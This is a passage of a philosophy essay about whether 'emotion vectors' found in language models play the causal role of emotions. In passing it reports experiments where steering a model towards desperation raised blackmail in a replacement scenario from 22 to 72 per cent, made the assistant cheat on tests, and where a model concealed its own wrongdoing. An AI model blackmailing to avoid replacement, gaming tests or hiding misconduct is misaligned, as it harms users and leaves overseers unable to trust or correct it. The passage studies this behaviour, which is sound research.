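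The steering results are the best answer to the objection about *motivation*. Goldenberg and Gross say that a motivational shift changes the probability, speed and character of actions. Steering towards "desperate" raised the probability of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and strong steering towards anger led the model to take open revenge instead of blackmailing. A language model sends emails and writes code by producing tokens, so any change in its motivation would have to show up as a change in token probabilities. This answers the reply Goldenberg and Gross might make, that steering is "merely a shift in the probability of the next token".

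*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that steering a model that processes images and text changed its decision criterion for hazards, or how much evidence it needs before it judges something dangerous. This looks more like reorganisation. Tooby and Cosmides put a change of this kind first on their list of what fear does.

The objection is strongest on duration. Goldenberg and Gross ask for a *sustained* change across several systems, but in the blackmail experiments the researchers sustained the change themselves by adding the vector throughout. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, but that is only a correlation. A better test would start with an ordinary threat and check whether attention, deliberation and choices all change together for a while. If suppressing the vector then reversed all three changes, the evidence would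 be much like that for a central state of aggression in flies.

### Emotions or situations?

Peiris suggests that the vectors may not represent emotions. A model might represent its situation, such as being under pressure with few options left, and then continue as texts about such situations usually do. Because people describe these situations in emotional language, a vector taken from stories about desperation would partly match the representation of the situation. Steering would work because of this overlap.

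Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview. In one test, the model tries to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rises while the model struggles, falls when it settles on a trivial approach, and briefly rises again when it has doubts. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rise as it presents an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this would be odd if the vectors were functional emotions, since the model has achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with incorrect proofs when they think they have finished.

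Vectors for "paranoia" and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model more careful. If other vectors have the same effects as emotion vectors, the emotion vectors may have no distinctive role. However, two states can have similar effects on one task and still differ overall. For example, steering Sonnet 4.5 towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, even though happiness and sadness have different roles.

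A causal-role theorist may also not have to choose between the two readings. On many theories, fear includes an appraisal of the situation as dangerous. If a model's representation of having no good options led to extreme measures across many tasks and interrupted its other goals, that representation would already play much of the causal role of desperation. Peiris's reading would be more damaging if the emotion vectors were side effects and something else drove the behaviour. To test this, Peiris proposes measuring the vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed its own wrongdoing, which Anthropic had analysed with other tools. If the vectors did not become more active while features for concealment were highly active, they would fail to capture an important cause of the model's behaviour.

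### The role without the feeling

Suppose later experiments fill these gaps and show that danger triggers a lasting state in a model, and that this state narrows the model's attention to the threat and puts safety ahead of its other goals. Anyone who defines fear by that role would have to accept that fear had occurred in a machine with no evolutionary past. Scarantino could still deny it, unless training had favoured the state for achieving safety. James could also deny it, because the model has no body whose changes it could feel.

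The experiments would not show whether the model feels afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the effects of internal states on choices and text, and the results would be the same whether or not feeling accompanied those states. Someone who thinks that playing the right causal role is enough for feeling could draw a stronger conclusion, but they would need a separate argument for that view.

Rust's essay in The Transmitter argues in the other direction, that something like emotions can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has feelings. But that doesn't mean it has none, and the Anthropic team did not try to find out whether it does. Their study shows only that researchers can identify states with some of the effects of emotions without first settling whether the model feels them.

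## Who decides which capacity an emotion's causal role serves?

Steering a language model with its "desperate" vector changes which words the model produces next, how often it cheats and how it treats users. To say which of these effects is the vector's causal-role function, we have to name a system that contains the vector and the capacity of that system we want to explain. Cummins's schema doesn't specify either. If researchers can choose them freely, the same state might count as an emotion for one team but not for another.

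### Functions that are too cheap

Clouds have a causal-role function in the water cycle, because they produce rain. The heart's thumping has one in medical diagnosis, because it helps doctors identify illness. Critics think the causal-role account counts too many effects as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* adds the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and acts as a one-way valve. The dirt helps the pipe control the flow of liquid, but it would be odd to call this its function.

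Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving only if it breaks a complex capacity into simpler, different ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this excludes the case of dirt blocking a pipe, because blocking the flow is neither simpler than what the pipe does nor really different from it.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, objects that Cummins lists the symptoms of an interesting explanation without saying what makes it interesting. To show which kind of organisation matters, Craver compares the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Each portion of gin contributes to the total volume, which stays the same if the portions are stirred or swapped. A heart can't be swapped with a kidney, because each does a different job at a particular place and time. For Craver, a part has a role in a mechanism because of how it fits into this kind of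 organisation.

Neither restriction excludes the original examples. Seas, clouds and rivers do different things, in a certain order, to keep water moving. Diagnosis also needs several quite different parts, including a heart, a stethoscope and a trained ear. A causal-role theorist must therefore accept that clouds and heart sounds have functions.

That causes little trouble with clouds, but it matters for emotions because the capacity need not be good for anyone. Craver accepts that heart disease has mechanisms, and that things such as cholesterol play a role in them. Fear plays a role in stress-related illness in the same way.

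### What depends on our interests

Craver calls explanations of this kind "ineliminably perspectival", because they rely on a shared assumption that some capacity matters. Saying that the heart is for making a noise sounds absurd until we think of a suitable context, such as diagnosis or perhaps the development of hearing in a fetus. According to Craver, Valerie Hardcastle argued in 1999 that the choice of capacity depends on accepted theories, the research community, the background to the research and the biases of individual scientists.

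Different specialists may also assign different functions to the same part. In an example from Fagerberg and Garson, a cardiologist says that the heart's function is pumping, and a pulmonologist says that it is bringing nutrients to cells. Fagerberg and Garson argue that only a trait's immediate effect is its function, and they reject the view that the two answers are equally right.

The philosopher John Searle drew a stronger conclusion in 1995, arguing that functions exist only because we value certain things, such as survival. On his view, if we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better.

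Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, thinks Searle confuses what is true with what is worth knowing. Weber treats a statement about a function as having four blanks, for a part, an activity, a system and a "goal state", which need not be anybody's goal. If we leave out the goal state, the statement is neither true nor false, just as "the function of X is to regulate blood sugar" is neither until we say what X is. Once we fill in all four, the statement is true if the system depends on the part's activity to have the goal state. Oxygen transport, for example, depends on the heart's pumping whether or not anybody cares about oxygen. Weber accepts that there may be infinitely many functions, very few of which are scientifically interesting.

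We should therefore separate two claims:

- Which capacity to explain depends on our interests.
- Once we have chosen a capacity, what contributes to it is a matter of fact.

Weber also suggests that biologists who agree about everything else may disagree about a part's function because they have different goal states in mind.

Both claims apply to definitions of emotion. Suppose we define fear as a state that protects a creature by giving its safety priority over its other goals. Whether a rat's state fits this definition is then a matter of fact, which does not change if a scientist is studying stress-related illness in rats. But we still need a reason to include protection in the definition and not illness.

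### One vector, three capacities

The "desperate" vector has a different role relative to each of three capacities.

| System | Capacity to explain | What the vector contributes | Whose desperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Predicting what any character will write next | Makes words that suit desperation more likely | The character's |
| The AI assistant | Getting through a task | Changes priorities when ordinary methods fail | The assistant's, if anyone's |
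| A company's service | Giving users what they want | Registers that a user urgently needs help | The user's |

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the desperation vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely and "pleased" and "amusing" less likely. This helps the network predict what a ruined gambler in a novel will say, or how a tenant will write to a landlord, whether or not the desperate person exists. The vector does not by itself track a particular person's emotions over time. In predicting text, it looks more like a novelist's understanding of desperation than like desperation itself.

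Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing. They suggest that emotion-related mechanisms the model learned in order to predict text could have been adapted to guide this character's actions, much as emotions help people regulate their behaviour. When the assistant's ordinary methods fail, the vector makes it more likely to try something drastic. The vector looks most like an emotion when its role is to guide the assistant, because in that role it changes what an agent prioritises.

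The emotion would belong to the assistant rather than the whole network, which can also write a calm character's words. The assistant is a character too, but unlike Hamlet, whose grief is only part of a story, it can send real emails and write code that people run, so its desperation could have effects outside a story.

"Getting through a task" can mean passing a set of tests or solving the problem behind them, and the steering results are the same on either reading. The vector helps the assistant pass the tests by making it cheat, but hinders it in solving the problem.

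**Pleasing users.** In one of the team's test messages, a user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" vector is active just before the model replies, which could help a company's service deal with the most urgent problem first. In this role, the vector resembles a nurse's note that a patient is in severe pain, which is useful whether or not the nurse is also in pain.

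The "loving" vector, by contrast, was active before the reply to all 12 messages in this test, including one from a user whose coworker had taken credit for their work. The users did not all express love, so this vector seems to have more to do with how the assistant was about to respond. The same test can therefore pick up one emotion that looks like the user's and another that looks like the assistant's.

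The vector can have all three roles at once. Two people may agree about the result of every experiment even if one says the vector only helps to predict text and the other says it is the assistant's desperation. To settle their disagreement, they need a reason to think one of these capacities is the one that matters for emotions. Philosophers have proposed several ways to identify the relevant capacity without appealing to what investigators find interesting.

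### Survival and other biological goals

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini propose that a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to one of an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Neurons produce both electrical signals and heat, but only producing the signals is their function, because the heat is incidental. Lucky accidents do not count either. If a headache sends you to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys your office, it has saved your life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches.

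On this account, fear has the function of getting animals out of danger, whether or not selection favoured it for that. Piccinini, in *Teleological Functions*, counts this as an advantage, because we typically don't know a trait's selection history and perhaps never could. Making people ill is not a function of fear, even when fear does so, because illness serves none of the four goals.

The account also offers a standard for malfunction. In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi defend selected effects against the account. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini report one of their objections, which imagines a pneumonia pandemic so severe that most people's lungs no longer supply their blood with oxygen. Lungs would then no longer contribute regularly to survival, so they would seem to have lost their function. Dong and Piccinini reply that we should look at what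 lungs do when they *do* contribute. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but when sperm contribute to reproduction, they almost always do so by fertilising one. Similarly, most fears of trees that might hide leopards are false alarms, but when such a fear helps someone survive, it does so by getting them away from a leopard.

Dong and Piccinini suggest that a contribution is regular enough for a function if natural selection *could* act on it. Hundertmark replies in a comment that their account then can't avoid appealing to selection. He also asks whether at least one trait of the type must actually make the contribution. If none has to, wombs would have the function of releasing eggs, since this would serve reproduction if wombs could do it. If at least one must, he thinks the pandemic example is still a problem.

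Hundertmark is right that the test reintroduces selection, but it does not require past selection. A useful new mutation passes at once because selection could favour it in future.

Current language models have no biological goals of this kind. They do not grow up or have offspring, and the threat to replace the assistant in the experiment was part of a fictional scenario. For artefacts, Dong and Piccinini base function on the users' goals. The vector's function would then be whatever it regularly does for the model's users. This favours the third capacity, under which the desperation seemed to be the user's.

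### Keeping oneself going

Searle holds that biologists choose survival because they value it, so one could still ask why survival should be special. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, look for the answer in the organism itself. They start with a candle flame, which helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporising the wax and drawing in oxygen. A system like this must behave in a certain way or cease to exist, regardless of any observer's interests.

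The parts of a flame still have no functions, because they all help to produce a single pattern. On the organizational account, a trait has a function only if it meets three conditions:

- The trait helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- The system produces and maintains the trait.
- The system produces several distinct structures, which help to maintain it in different ways.

Fear in a rat meets all three conditions. It helps keep the rat alive, and the living rat grows and nourishes the brain circuits that fear depends on. A parent's fear for a child is harder to fit, because it may put the parent in danger. Mossio and colleagues have the same difficulty with reproductive organs, which do not help maintain the individual that has them. They suggest that these organs have functions in a larger system of successive generations, but admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory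 of such systems.

A language model fails the second condition because it does not build or repair the weights on which its "desperate" vector depends. Those weights are stored on a company's computers and would stay the same even if nobody ever ran the model again.

But if we count the company as the system, the vector might help to maintain a system that maintains it. The model attracts customers, their payments keep the company in business, and the company keeps the model running. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, but they allow something similar for the heart's sound. Pumping is the heart's primary function, and its sound may have a secondary function in a more complex way of life that includes medicine. Even if the vector had such a function in a company, that function would be to help keep the company going, which would be no reason to attribute desperation to the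 assistant.

This example also suggests that our interests still play a part, since we can draw the boundary around the model or around the company. Mossio and colleagues accept that what counts as the most basic form of self-maintenance depends on context, but they deny that it is arbitrary once the context is fixed. The natural boundary is fairly clear for an animal, and it would also be clear for a robot that found its own power and replaced its own worn parts. If such a robot had a state that made it stop whatever it was doing to avoid damage, that state would have a function for the robot itself.

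The organizational account brings back only a little history, since it doesn't require a trait to have ancestors. Read strictly, its second condition excludes an instant duplicate's heart at first, because the duplicate's body did not produce it, but the body starts to maintain the heart at once. On this account, a trait also loses its function when it no longer does anything useful, even if selection once favoured it.

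### What people use a system for

AI systems are artefacts, so perhaps the people who make and use them determine what their parts are for. A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, develops this idea to explain what the internal states of AI systems represent. On this account, a system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if developers trained it only to predict the next word.

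It is less obvious that the parts of a neural network can get functions in this way, because nobody designs them individually. According to the paper, Hurshman argued in 2024 that they get no functions from anyone's intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts do. The paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the paper argues that forming the plates was therefore a function of the minerals. Likewise, a part of a network has a function if it contributes to what people use the system for, even if nobody knows that it does.

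This is a good answer to Hurshman. Nobody designed the "desperate" vector, but if a bank uses a chatbot to help its customers and the vector helps the chatbot detect urgent cases, then helping to detect them is one of the vector's functions. Unlike Cummins's account, this one allows for malfunction. The chatbot is supposed to help, so something has gone wrong if the vector stays inactive when a customer writes that they are about to lose their home.

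Deployment functions require no training history. The paper presents this as an advantage, because researchers who look inside AI systems mostly want to know how the parts affect the tasks people now use them for. An accidental copy of a trained model would have the same deployment functions as the original as soon as people put it to the same use.

Interests, however, matter more to deployment functions than they do on Weber's view, where they affect only which functions we investigate. Deployment functions would not exist if nobody wanted the system to do anything. People may also want incompatible things from it, as when a company deploys a chatbot to give honest advice and a customer uses it to write a fraudulent letter. By the paper's definition, the chatbot has both functions, so the same internal state could be working well by one standard and badly by the other.

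That may be acceptable in a theory of what a network's states represent, which is all the paper offers, but it would be a strange result for a theory of emotion. Suppose a company supplies the same network to a novelist and to a bank. The vector's function would be to make fictional characters convincing for the novelist and to spot urgent requests for the bank, although nothing inside the network had changed. People use animals' emotions too. A farmer may keep a nervous dog because its barking warns him of foxes, but the dog would be just as afraid if he had no use for the warning.
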